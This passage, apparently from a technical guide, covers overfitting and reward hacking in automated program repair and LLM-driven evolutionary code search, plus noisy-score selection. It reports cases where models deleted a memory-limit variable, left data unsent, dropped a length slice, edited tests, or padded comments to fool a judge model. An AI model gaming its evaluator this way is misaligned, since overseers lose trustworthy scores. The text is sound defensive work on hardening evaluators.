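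GenProg's developers responded partly by studying the problem themselves. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, by Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, argues that benchmarks need a deterministic way to tell whether a defect has been repaired. When the MIT paper went to press, the MIT researchers understood that the developers knew about the harness errors and were correcting them. The crash error was gone, but the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code. Le Goues was later a co-author of *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues), which starts from the premise that repair tools can overfit their tests. When GenProg's four creators received an award in 2019 for their first paper, they titled their talk *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019).

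### Selecting on parts of the suite

GenProg adds up the test results and selects candidates by their totals. Several other methods use the same tests but change how the results determine which candidates reproduce.

One approach is to score each generation on a fresh random subset of the tests. Suppose there are 100 tests and each generation uses ten. An edit that special-cases a single test gains a point only when that test is drawn, which happens in 10% of generations. An edit that fixes 20 tests at once gains something in about 90% of them. With the full suite, both edits would gain in every generation. Random subsets therefore favour changes that help broadly, and they require a tenth as many test runs per candidate. But a good program can die out in a generation whose subset omits the tests it does well on. Gonçalves and Silva (2013) went as far as using a single random training case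 in some generations and all the data in others. On three sets of pharmaceutical data, most variants of this method overfitted less than standard genetic programming.

Limiting program size discourages memorization, because a program that stores answers must grow with each one. Designers can set a maximum size, subtract a length penalty from the fitness score, or shorten the winning program afterwards. A size limit does not prevent deletion, since a program that exits immediately is already very short. Smith and colleagues tested one version of this idea by comparing GenProg's patches before and after it removed unneeded edits, and found no significant difference in their performance on held-out tests.

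Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, does not use the total. To choose each parent, the search reshuffles the test cases and keeps only the candidates in the whole population that do best on the first case. It then filters those candidates by the second case, and so on until one is left or the cases run out. If several remain, it picks one at random.

Here are three programs and four cases:

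| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| C | fail | fail | pass | pass | 2 |

Half the time, case 1 or case 2 comes first and eliminates C. A and B then tie on everything except case 3, which eliminates B, so A becomes the parent. A quarter of the time, case 4 comes first, and C wins at once because no other program passes it. In the remaining quarter, case 3 comes first and eliminates B. A then wins if the next case is 1 or 2, and C wins if it is 4. In total, A wins in 16 of the 24 possible orders, C in 8 and B in none.

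B and C have the same total score, so selection on the total treats them equally. Roulette-wheel selection would pick A with probability 3/7 and B and C with probability 2/7 each, while always selecting the top scorer would pick only A. But C is the only program with code that solves case 4, whereas A already solves every case that B does. A search that keeps both A and C has some chance of combining them into a program that passes every case.

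Helmuth and Spector (2015) compared selection methods on 29 problems from introductory programming textbooks, and counted a run as a success only if its program also passed test cases not used in the search. On most of the problems, lexicase succeeded more often than tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and takes the one with the best total. This is good evidence that lexicase finds more programs that generalize. These results do not show that a program that passes all the training cases is more likely to be correct if lexicase found it than if another method did.

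Lexicase selection can even help an exploit. Suppose the population also included a program D that passed all four cases by exiting with code 0, under a harness like the one for libtiff. Roulette-wheel selection would choose D with probability 4/11. Lexicase would choose it under all 24 case orders, because A, B and C each fail at least one case. Lexicase can also favor a partial exploit. If C passed case 4 only because an edit had hard-coded the answer, it would still have supplied a third of the parents before D was added.

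Test results give these methods little information in program repair. Most of the 105 defects had only one failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all the others. A candidate halfway to a repair had the same pattern of passes and failures as the original, and scored no higher. Qi and colleagues suggest that genetic search then degenerates into random search, which fits the report that RSRepair found patches faster than GenProg.

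### What no selection rule can remove

A selection rule works from a table of results like the one above. If a wrong program passes every case the search has, its row is identical to a correct program's, and no reordering, sampling or weighting of the columns can separate them. Two kinds of exploit produce such rows. Some candidates interfere with the evaluator, for example by deleting the reference file or making the test script exit early. Others satisfy tests that all check only a weak condition, such as "the output is in order", or remove a feature that no test requires.

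Telling these candidates apart requires information that isn't in the table. A second test suite catches the deleted feature if it exercises that feature, but it won't catch a forged exit code if it runs in the same harness. It also becomes less useful each time someone uses its results to choose between candidates. Extra tests can help even when nobody knows the correct outputs. Yang (2017) describes Opad, which generates new inputs and rejects patches that crash or misuse memory on them. Opad filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR, but it would miss a patch that returns the wrong number without crashing or misusing memory.

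Human repairs are another source of information. Prophet, a system from the MIT group, learned features of successful patches from the revision histories of open-source projects and used them to rank candidates before testing. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with two for GenProg. Prophet tested the patches most likely to be correct first, but the tests themselves were no better at separating correct patches from incorrect ones.

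### Patches by language models

Large language models have much more of this kind of prior knowledge because they are trained on vast amounts of human code, and they can use the bug report as well as the tests. A smaller share of their plausible patches should therefore be wrong, and the evidence is consistent with that. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three model-based repair tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects that accepts a patch if selected tests pass. They ran the projects' full test suites, generated inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and inspected the differences by hand.

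About 8% of the patches had counted as correct although they failed the developers' full suite. Nearly 30% of the plausible patches behaved differently from the human fix on some input. Many of those differences were harmless or debatable, but the researchers judged 28.6% of the differing patches to be certainly wrong. Together these errors had inflated the tools' reported success rates by about six percentage points. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 were wrong. The programs, bugs and test suites differ, so the two results can't be compared closely, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by how patches were counted.

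Those tools produced patches for one issue at a time. A long evolutionary search adds selection pressure on the same tests, and some of the model-driven searches that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored did overfit them. Models can also recognize a test and special-case it or edit the test file, which the EvilGenie benchmark is designed to measure. GenProg deleted a reference file through a random edit, but a model that has read the test harness can find the same exploit without many random trials.

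## Building an evaluator that is hard to exploit

An evaluator that works in a short search may fail in a longer one. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that reward hacking rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as agents went from 10 optimisation steps to 100. In the same paper, prompting the model to criticise its own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in score, cut hacking by 17 to 19 points in some runs on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs. The prompts had no consistent effect on a second benchmark, and in some settings hacking increased. Unlike this method, checks in the evaluator don't depend on how the model responds to a prompt.

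Several well-described cases come from research on computer systems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) predicted that AI would take over much of the algorithm design in that field, leaving researchers to formulate the problems. In a blog post, Brooker (2025) highlighted the paper's two warnings about evaluators, that solutions may overfit narrow workloads and that they may exploit loopholes. He added that people who build AI systems already know about both risks, but he expected testing to become the most important part of a software engineer's job. The extended version of the paper, *Let the Barbarians In*, runs three search frameworks on ten systems problems and describes several exploits they found.

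### What the candidate may edit

In these searches, the candidate is often part of the evaluator's own code. SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes the language model as modifying "the salient parts of the evaluation framework". The function being evolved may sit in the same file as the constraints on it. The editable region has also grown. According to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines across a codebase.

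One of the ten problems, Prism, was to place language models on GPUs as cheaply as possible without exceeding the GPUs' memory. When the model could rewrite the whole file, it deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Code that used the variable then raised an error, but the program caught it and continued, so the limit no longer applied. In another problem, Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses routes for copying data between clouds. When it could rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that left some of the data unsent and appeared to cut costs by 90%.

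*Let the Barbarians In* reports that using full rewrites leads to more reward hacking than using diffs, but it gives no counts. It argues that diffs would have protected the memory limit variable, because it can sit outside the markers around the editable code. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* likewise describes the code outside the marked block as immutable.

However, Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve 0.5.1 did not enforce the markers. It applied diffs anywhere in the file, and its default prompt did not tell the model that any part was off limits. In one run, the model cut a data structure outside the markers from 22 fields to 5. The researchers propose adding about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the markers, and one sentence to the prompt. Designers can test this protection by submitting a diff that changes a protected line. It is safer to keep the protected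 code in separate files that the evaluator restores before every run, which also works with full rewrites.

### What the candidate and the model can read

The designer should set separate limits on the data that the candidate program reads while it runs and on the prompt that the language model reads before writing the program. The program should receive the inputs for its task and nothing that reveals the expected outputs. FunSearch's programs altered a stored answer, but even a program that can only read the answer can copy it. In Poudel and colleagues' design, the evaluator gives each candidate 17 measurements per token and five general facts, such as the number of tokens it may keep.

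Deciding what the model should read is harder, because code that helps it write valid programs may also show it where the checks are weak. Google Cloud's service has a setting, off by default, that adds the fixed code around the editable block to the prompt. On Cloudcast, showing the model the simulator's internals led it to waste iterations on irrelevant details. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends showing only the signature of the target function and a few helpers.

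The evaluator's feedback also reveals information about the tests. The same paper varied this feedback on a scheduling problem, in which a program must finish jobs by a deadline using cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any time. When the model saw only the total cost, the search reduced cost by 7.7%. Adding the five worst scenarios to the feedback raised the reduction to 13.0%, but breaking down every scenario lowered it to 10.2%, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

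Hiding the evaluator's code makes a model less likely to find a flaw by reading it, but random edits can still find one by chance, as GenProg's did.

### Which properties of the output to check

An output invariant is a property that every valid output must have, regardless of quality. In Poudel and colleagues' memory-compression study, the missing invariant was the length of the returned list. The original code used a standard function to reorder all the token positions so that the k best came last, then kept only those with the slice `[-k:]`. The mutation that kept every token had dropped this slice. At 88% compression of a 4,096-token prompt, it should have returned 491 positions (k = 491) but returned all 4,096.

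Two of four runs produced this exploit. Both reported 95.6 on the benchmark, against 95.7 with no compression, which made the researchers suspicious enough to inspect which tokens the rules kept. They then added one line to the evaluator:

```python
assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget
```

When Poudel and colleagues restored the slice and rescored the two programs, one got 68.2 and the other 27.0. Two published rules written by people scored 70.6 and 69.2 on the same test. The exploit had hidden the fact that both programs were worse than the human-written rules. It may also have made them worse, because once a program keeps every token, changes to how it ranks tokens no longer affect its score, and selection stops favouring good rankings.

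The full check also requires the positions to be unique and to lie between 0 and L − 1, where L is the length of the prompt. Without the uniqueness test, a rule could fill its quota with repeats. The range test matters because Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so −1 and L − 1 refer to the same token but would pass the uniqueness test as different positions.

An invariant can also be too strict. Some good rules keep tokens in blocks of 20, and at the same setting such a rule keeps 24 blocks, or 480 tokens. Requiring exactly 491 would reject it. For these rules, the researchers require only that the positions are unique, in range and not empty, and that every prompt in a batch keeps the same number. A rule that kept every block would satisfy all of that, so the limit depends on a block selector that the candidate cannot alter. An upper bound closes the gap without excluding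 the honest rule:

```python
assert len(kept_indices) <= cache_budget + block_length
```

Rejecting scores that look too good would work less well, because the study's best legitimate rule also scored 95.6 when it discarded only a quarter of the memory. A score near the maximum is a good reason to inspect a program, but the length of its output shows whether it exploited the evaluator.

The exploit returned in a later run of 1,500 iterations, at 83% compression. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the study's best rule. At iteration 1,264, a new top program scored 95.6 by dropping the same slice, this time from a function that the markers were supposed to protect. The researchers discarded it and reported the earlier program. The length assertion would have rejected the later program, so it was evidently not active in that run. A check added after one failure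 should go into every evaluator for the task, along with the exploit as a test case.

The evaluator for the load-balancing problem in *Let the Barbarians In* was missing a different invariant. Some language models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The program had to spread copies of the experts over GPUs so that no GPU did much more work than the average. One candidate balanced the load well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. With 256 experts and eight GPUs, for example, it would have only about eight experts to place, which is much easier. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

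Many invariants can be found by asking what the output must conserve. The table lists such checks for the compression task and three of the systems problems. The rule about copies comes from the researchers, and the other checks in the last three rows are ways to enforce the stated task.

| Task | A way to score well without doing it | Check on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a model's memory | Keep every token | The number of positions fits the budget |
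| Balance load across GPUs | Give most experts no work | Every expert has a copy, and tokens processed equal tokens received |
| Copy data between clouds | Leave some data unsent | Every piece reaches every destination |
| Reorder a table to speed up queries | Drop awkward rows | The table holds the same rows and values as before |

Some requirements cannot be fully checked. Deciding whether two arbitrary database queries always return the same result is impossible in general, so an evaluator for rewritten queries can only test examples. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO, a benchmark for speeding up software, were hacks that correctness tests missed, so candidates also need review after scoring.

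### Where the score is computed

Output checks protect the score only if the candidate can't interfere with them. If the candidate and the evaluator run in the same process, they share memory, so the candidate can replace the scoring function, change the stored answers or stop the program early. It can also return an object whose equality test is always true, so that a comparison with the right answer succeeds.

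Process isolation removes these routes. The evaluator starts the candidate as a separate process, preferably in a container or virtual machine, under an account that can't write to the evaluator's files. It sends the inputs, and the candidate returns plain data, such as a list of numbers in JSON. Python's pickle format is unsuitable because loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. Only the evaluator holds the expected answers, and it checks the invariants and computes the score after the candidate responds. Each candidate should start from a fresh copy of the environment, so that its changes can't affect later candidates' scores.

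The evaluator should also recompute every quantity that affects the score. In the Prism problem, it could take the candidate's list of placements, add up the memory used on each GPU, and compare the totals with limits from its own settings. Deleting the limit from the candidate's file would then have no effect on the check. The evaluator should also measure the candidate's running time itself, although timing GPU programs raises further problems.

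Isolating the evaluator would not have stopped the compression exploit, because the faulty rule returned an ordinary list of positions through the proper channel and did not tamper with the evaluator. The rule would still have scored 95.6. Conversely, a length assertion does not protect against a program that can switch it off.

Starting a container to isolate each candidate can take longer than running a small program, so designers often use a cascade, in which candidates must pass quick tests before they reach slower ones. In the 1,500-iteration compression run, about 12% of candidates passed every stage, and Poudel and colleagues estimate that the cascade saved about seven-eighths of the computation. A cascade needs the output checks at every stage, because an exploit that passes an early stage uses up computation in later ones.

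### What happens on an error

An evaluator has to give some result when a program crashes, runs out of time or returns nonsense, and a careless default can reward failure. In GenProg, a missing reference file counted as a perfect match. It is safest to give a candidate no credit unless every required step finishes and every check passes.

An evaluator can keep candidates from benefiting from missing results by fixing in advance the list of results it needs and treating any missing entry as a failure. Suppose a candidate averages 0.9 on 60 test cases and crashes on the 40 hardest. If the evaluator averages only the completed cases, the candidate scores 0.9 and beats a program that averages 0.7 on all 100. If each crash counts as zero, the candidate scores 0.54 and loses. The same applies to stages. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that, in a search for better teams of AI agents, some candidates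 scored highly by skipping one stage of the evaluation.

The frameworks handle invalid programs differently. ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs as material for new ones, but OpenEvolve does not have this restriction. Poudel and colleagues label a broken invariant "invalid output" and keep it separate from low quality. *Let the Barbarians In* advises giving invalid programs a penalised score above zero, because they may contain useful ideas. It offers some evidence for this from a search in which one candidate ran past its 600-second limit. A repaired version finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

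These two policies are compatible if the search stores failed programs for repair but ranks them below every valid program. Multiplying a failed program's score by a penalty isn't enough, because halving the ten-billion score from the circle-packing runs would still leave it far above that of any valid packing. Retrying a program after a timeout or syntax error is fairly safe, since those failures give it no advantage. But a program that breaks an invariant may have gained its score by doing so, and its code shouldn't appear in later prompts as an example of success.

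### The price of restriction

Every limit on what a candidate may change also excludes some good programs. Poudel and colleagues started five runs of 500 iterations each from a rule that combined five measurements of each token. Candidates could also use the three measurements in the study's best rule, which the interface documented, but no evolved program used any of them. The best results that didn't exploit the evaluator in these runs were far below 91.2.

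The researchers then shrank the editable region to just the scoring formula, but the new starting file listed the richer measurements as required inputs. One 500-iteration run from this file reached 90.1. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that what the region contains can matter more than its size. People may make most of the discovery when they choose those contents. The starting version of the study's best rule, which drew on a review of published methods, already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only about 0.2.

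The edit format can also hurt results. One model the team wanted to try wrote diffs too malformed for OpenEvolve to read. Dria's *evolution strategies analysis*, a company blog post, reports that a small model scored 1.10x with full rewrites and 0.793x with diffs in the same time (0.9 hours). Full rewrites also give a model more room to game the score, so the comparison means little unless someone has inspected the winning programs.

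*Let the Barbarians In* recommends starting with diffs and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that doesn't need to evolve. Starting from several different programs also adds variety, and it leaves the limits on editing in place. On the table-reordering problem, runs that began with copies of the best published method never scored above 0.74, while a varied set of starting programs led to a score of 0.7755.

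An evaluator with strong isolation and output checks can allow looser limits on editing, because it tests what a program returns. If it relies on protected lines inside the candidate's own file, the editable region has to stay small.

### Judge models as evaluators

Ordinary code cannot test for some goals, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is harmful, so designers often use a language model or a trained classifier as the evaluator. Its ratings become less reliable on inputs unlike the examples it learned from. A search that rewards high ratings tends to move towards inputs that the evaluator overrates.

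Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues met this problem in Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe replies, so that developers can find weaknesses. The score was the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply was unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the prompts grew so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target model. The classifier began to label safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares candidates, which Samvelyan called more resilient. He gave no figures, and the team seems to have replaced the classifier as well as switching to comparisons, so we can't tell which change helped.

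Comparison should help for several reasons. Seeing a harmless reply next to a harmful one gives the judge a reference point. Comparison also separates candidates whose ratings are all near the maximum. As with rank-based selection, one absurdly high rating can't dominate the choice of parents.

Pairwise judging does not remove a bias that favours one side. Suppose an honest candidate deserves 6 and a rival deserves 4, but the rival contains a phrase that leads the judge to add 3 points. The rival wins by 7 to 6, and as the new incumbent it beats other honest candidates. Such a bias can be broader than a preference for one phrase. A team at OpenAI trained a language model too hard on scores from a model that rated how positive a text was, and the language model began steering every story it was tested on towards a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who worked on it, suggested that the rating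 model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A judge with that preference would also choose the wedding story in a direct comparison.

Comparisons also lack an absolute standard. If two prompts both fail to produce an unsafe reply, one still wins, so the archive can fill with failed prompts unless candidates must also pass a separate test. Judges may favour the answer shown first, and a common remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree. Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so a search that replaces its incumbent after each loss could cycle indefinitely without improving.

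A judge is also easier to fool when it reads a candidate's description of itself. Julien Pourcel and colleagues built ACES, a system for generating varied programming puzzles and sorting them by the skills they require. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled them. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments that listed advanced skills the puzzle supposedly needed, and the labeller copied those skills into its labels without checking the code. Many of the puzzles were simple scripts with false labels, which made the archive look more varied than it was. The team fixed this by showing the labeller the code without comments. Function and variable names can still mislead a judge, so designers may want to replace them with neutral ones.

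A judge is under less optimization pressure when it only filters entries and another measure supplies the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used this design with an AI agent that searches for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of models. A proposal could proceed to training only if a judge model with web search rated its surprise above 60, and benchmarks then determined its score. The filtered search did better than the unfiltered one on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and equally well on power seeking. Its winning methods were also rated as more novel, but those ratings came from a judge model, so they are weak evidence that the ideas were new.

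A filter gives candidates no reward for exceeding its threshold, but an agent can still get a bad candidate through by trying repeatedly. In that experiment, a rejected proposal used up one iteration, and the agent could resubmit without limit. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of unoriginal proposals and its errors are independent, at least one of 20 such proposals will get through about 64% of the time. An agent that rewords its proposal after each rejection could succeed more often. Designers can limit resubmissions, or also require approval from a second judge whose verdicts the agent never sees.

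## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated when scores are noisy

Even if an evaluator has no flaw that a candidate can exploit and its scores are right on average, the top-scoring candidate will usually be worse than its score suggests. A score can be high because the candidate is good or because the noise was positive, and picking the highest score favours both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about analysts who estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the argument applies to anything ranked by imperfect estimates.

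The paper's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so taking it at face value overestimates that option's value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper.

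The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the best option then needs less luck to score highest. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces their original figures, which were too low because of an error in the simulation. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the best option scores highest 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations (first published as 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, the best option scores highest 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07. Late in an evolutionary search, many candidates are small edits of one another, so their true values are often close together and luck decides more of the ranking.

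### How much of a high score is real

Suppose the candidates' true values v follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σv². The measured score is m = v + e, where the noise e is independent of v and normal, with mean zero and variance σe². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given the score m is proportional to

exp[−(v − μ)² / 2σv²] × exp[−(m − v)² / 2σe²]

The first factor reflects how common candidates of value v are, and the second how likely such a candidate is to score m. The product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where

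(v − μ) / σv² = (m − v) / σe²

Solving for v gives the expected true value:

E[v | m] = μ + [σv² / (σv² + σe²)] (m − μ)

This is the earlier rule for splitting a lead, without exploits. The fraction in brackets is the share of the lead that is real on average, and the rest is the amount by which the winner's score is too high.

With 1,000 candidates, μ = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 4.6. On average, half of that score comes from noise, so the winner's expected true value is about 2.3. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates.

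| Candidates scored | Best score | Expected true value of the top scorer | True value of the best candidate present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Scoring more candidates still finds better ones, but here the best score rises twice as fast as the true value of the candidate that received it. A search that scores each candidate once also usually misses the best one, which among 1,000 candidates is typically worth 3.2 (last column).

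The formula needs a value for μ, and one reader of the blog post objected that the choice of prior isn't obvious. This is easier in a search, which produces hundreds of scores from which to estimate the mean and spread. Smith and Winkler also describe a version for cases where the mean is uncertain. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that this version pulls each estimate towards a mix of the prior mean and the average of all the estimates. In an evolving population, μ should come from comparable candidates, such as others from the same generation, because an average that includes the weak early programs would shrink a late candidate's score too much.

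The formula also assumes normal distributions. It would count half of the ten-billion score from the circle-packing runs as real, so it is useful only once the evaluator rejects invalid output.

### Luck in the choice of test questions

A search can report a large improvement even when no candidate is better than any other. Suppose 200 programs each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator scores each on its own random set of 500 questions. The standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 200 normal draws averages 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 75.6%. Here σv is zero, so the formula gives an expected true accuracy of 70% whatever the score.

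Most evaluators give every candidate the same questions, which reduces this kind of luck. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Which of two candidates is ahead depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone gets *a* questions right and B alone gets *b* right, A's lead is (*a* − *b*)/500.

Suppose program A answers 360 questions correctly and program B answers 350. If they disagree on 50 questions, A wins 30 and B wins 20. Two equally good programs would split 50 questions at least that unevenly about 20% of the time. If they disagree on only 12 questions, A wins 11 and B wins one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. The same 10-question lead is therefore weak evidence that A is better in the first case and strong evidence in the second. These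 percentages hold for two programs chosen in advance, and they overstate the evidence for a program picked because it had the highest of 200 scores.

Now suppose the 200 equal programs are tested on the same questions and every pair disagrees on 10% of them. If their answers were independent, they would disagree on 42%. The variance of the difference between two programs' scores is 0.10/500. Each program contributes half of that, so the standard deviation is 1.00 point instead of 2.05. The best program scores about 72.7% on average, instead of 75.6%. The choice of questions still adds an error of about 1.8 points, but this error moves every score in the same direction, so picking the winner does not inflate it.

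When a search reuses the same shared questions in every generation, a child that keeps its parent's answers also keeps the points the parent gained by luck. Some genetic-programming searches limit this by drawing a fresh subset of questions for each generation, which keeps most of the benefit of sharing.

### Other sources of noise

Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, mention limited test data and errors in simulation as reasons why a score may differ from the true one. Searches over programs have several other common sources of noise:

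- The random seed can change the result when a candidate makes random choices, for example by starting a search from a random point or training a network from random initial weights.
- Running times vary with other jobs on the machine, the processor's temperature and what is already in its cache. If the score is a speedup over a baseline, a single slow measurement of the baseline raises every candidate's score. A baseline that ran 10% slow would make an unchanged program look 1.1 times as fast.
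- A judge model that samples its replies may rate the same answer 6 on one occasion and 8 on another.

A result found by luck can still be reliable. When AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for circle packings, a lucky random seed may lead the program to an excellent packing. The evaluator can check that packing exactly, so its score isn't noisy and the optimizer's curse doesn't apply to it. The curse does apply to the program, which may do worse with the next seed, but this matters only to someone who wants to reuse the program.

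### Why erratic candidates win

Some candidates' scores are often noisier than others', and picking the top score then favours the noisiest candidates. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50 and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors and ranged from 36 to 60 in the reader's trial. Someone who picks the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50.

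The same thing happens in a larger search. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise in their scores has standard deviation 1 for half of them (the steady half) and 3 for the rest (the erratic half). The best score averages 4.3 in the steady half and 9.6 in the erratic half, so an erratic candidate nearly always wins. Applying the formula with each candidate's own noise reverses the order. The steady leader has an expected true value of 4.3 × 1/2, or about 2.1, while the erratic winner's is 9.6 × 1/10, or about 1.0.

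Smith and Winkler propose ranking candidates by expected true value instead of by raw estimate. If every candidate has the same noise, this reduces all the leads by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. The designer then learns only how much to believe the winning score. The correction changes the choice when noise differs among candidates, as it does here.

A candidate's offspring can inherit the erratic behaviour that made a lucky score possible, though not the score itself. For example, if a training recipe's results vary widely between random seeds, its variants' results probably will too. A search that scores each candidate only once can therefore select for variability, even when the designer wants a method that works every time.

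### When the search stores a lucky score

Elitism can make one lucky score affect the rest of a run. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (Liu, Fairbank and colleagues, 2016) gives pseudocode for the simplest elitist search. It stores one parent and its score, changes one randomly chosen part to make a child, and scores the child. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as high as the parent's stored score. Without noise, storing the score saves about half the evaluations. With noise, each child is scored once and compared with a stored score that may be high because of luck.

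Suppose the winner of the 200 equal programs becomes the parent. Its true accuracy is 70%, its stored score is 75.6%, and each child answers 500 fresh questions. The table gives the approximate chance that a child replaces the parent. In the last column, the search also rescores the parent on a separate set of fresh questions before each comparison.

| Child's true accuracy | Chance against the stored score | Chance against a rescored parent |
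|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.01% | 25% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 73% | 10% | 85% |
| 78% | 90% | over 99% |

About nine in ten children that are truly three points better than the parent fail to beat its stored score. The ones that do beat it are mostly lucky too. When a child with a true accuracy of 73% replaces the parent, its score averages about 76.5%, so the next improvement has to beat an even higher score.

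Arnold and Beyer analysed this process mathematically in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*. In their model, one parent produces one child by adding normally distributed random changes to all its coordinates, and the aim is to get close to a target point in a space with very many dimensions. They call the gap between the parent's stored score and its true value *overvaluation*. If the changes are too small to affect true value, the stored score after t generations contains the largest of t draws of noise, and overvaluation grows no faster than about √(log t). With larger changes, a child that is truly better sometimes replaces an overvalued parent, and the average overvaluation settles at a stable level. A considerable part of it builds up in the first few generations.

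Overvaluation made the model search stagnate for long periods. When the changes were small, almost no child replaced the parent if the search kept the parent's old score, but nearly half did if it rescored the parent every generation. Stagnation can also disrupt rules that adjust the size of the changes. A common rule shrinks the changes when fewer than one child in five succeeds. Under overvaluation, smaller changes can make success even rarer, so the rule keeps shrinking them. In one 40-dimensional run, Arnold and Beyer saw real progress in only two of the generations after generation 500.

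But a parent's inflated score also keeps out worse children, as the first row of the table shows. In Arnold and Beyer's model, with the size of the changes set optimally, the search that never rescored its parent gained at least as much per generation as the one that always did, and clearly more when the noise was strong. It also used half as many evaluations. Overvaluation was still higher than the ideal level they calculated, so they suggest that rescoring occasionally may work better than always or never doing it.

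Later work found an even larger advantage for keeping a candidate's stored score instead of rescoring it (Antipov and Doerr, 2024, *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*). They studied a search over strings of zeros and ones, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero and noise randomly flips bits before the evaluator reads the string. At the highest noise level they tested, an average of one flipped bit per evaluation, the search without rescoring found the perfect string within the time limit in all but one run. With rescoring, the search on 512-bit strings reached on average less than a tenth of the maximum score.

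A search that stores scores can overrate its parent, but it recovers once it finds a string whose true score is as high as the stored one, and such a string is usually only a few changes away. A search that rescores can also underrate its parent and then accept a worse child, which is easy to produce when the parent is nearly perfect. Overrating caused the one failed run, in which the search stored a lucky score for a string with three zeros among the bits that had counted as ones. Without a time limit, that search found the perfect string after about 9.1 million iterations.

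The recovery argument works only if mutation can produce a candidate as good as the stored score. Antipov and Doerr expect this to hold when mutation changes the true score by more than the noise does. That condition seems doubtful late in a search over programs, when most edits gain little or nothing and the noise is as large as before. If no program within reach can exceed 72%, a stored score of 75.6% will block nearly every real improvement. Their result is a good reason to doubt that rescoring always helps, but it doesn't justify trusting old scores in every search.

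A search that rescores candidates can also find the best one and then lose it. In *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms*, Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017) ran searches for a string of ten ones, scoring each string by its count of ones plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The better of two algorithms visited the perfect string in 97% of runs but returned it at the end in only 65%, with each figure taken at the settings that maximised it. In a second task, where each evaluation was a single simulated win or loss, the figures were 29% and 1%. The second task is unusually strict, because the best candidate wins every game and the runner-up wins 99.9%.

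When the best score stops rising, the score alone can't show whether a lucky score is blocking progress or the search has reached a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse. *An evolutionary approach to the identification of Cellular Automata* (2015) describes a search that temporarily switches elitism off when its best score has not changed for a set number of generations. The rule was meant to escape local optima, but it could also remove a parent with a lucky score.

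### Measuring the noise with an unchanged candidate

The designer can estimate σe directly by scoring the same candidate repeatedly. For example, they can submit the starting program to the full evaluator 20 times and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. Spacing the submissions throughout the run lets the scores reflect changes in the machine's load. Each submission needs a new seed and newly drawn questions, or the standard deviation will leave out the variation they cause.

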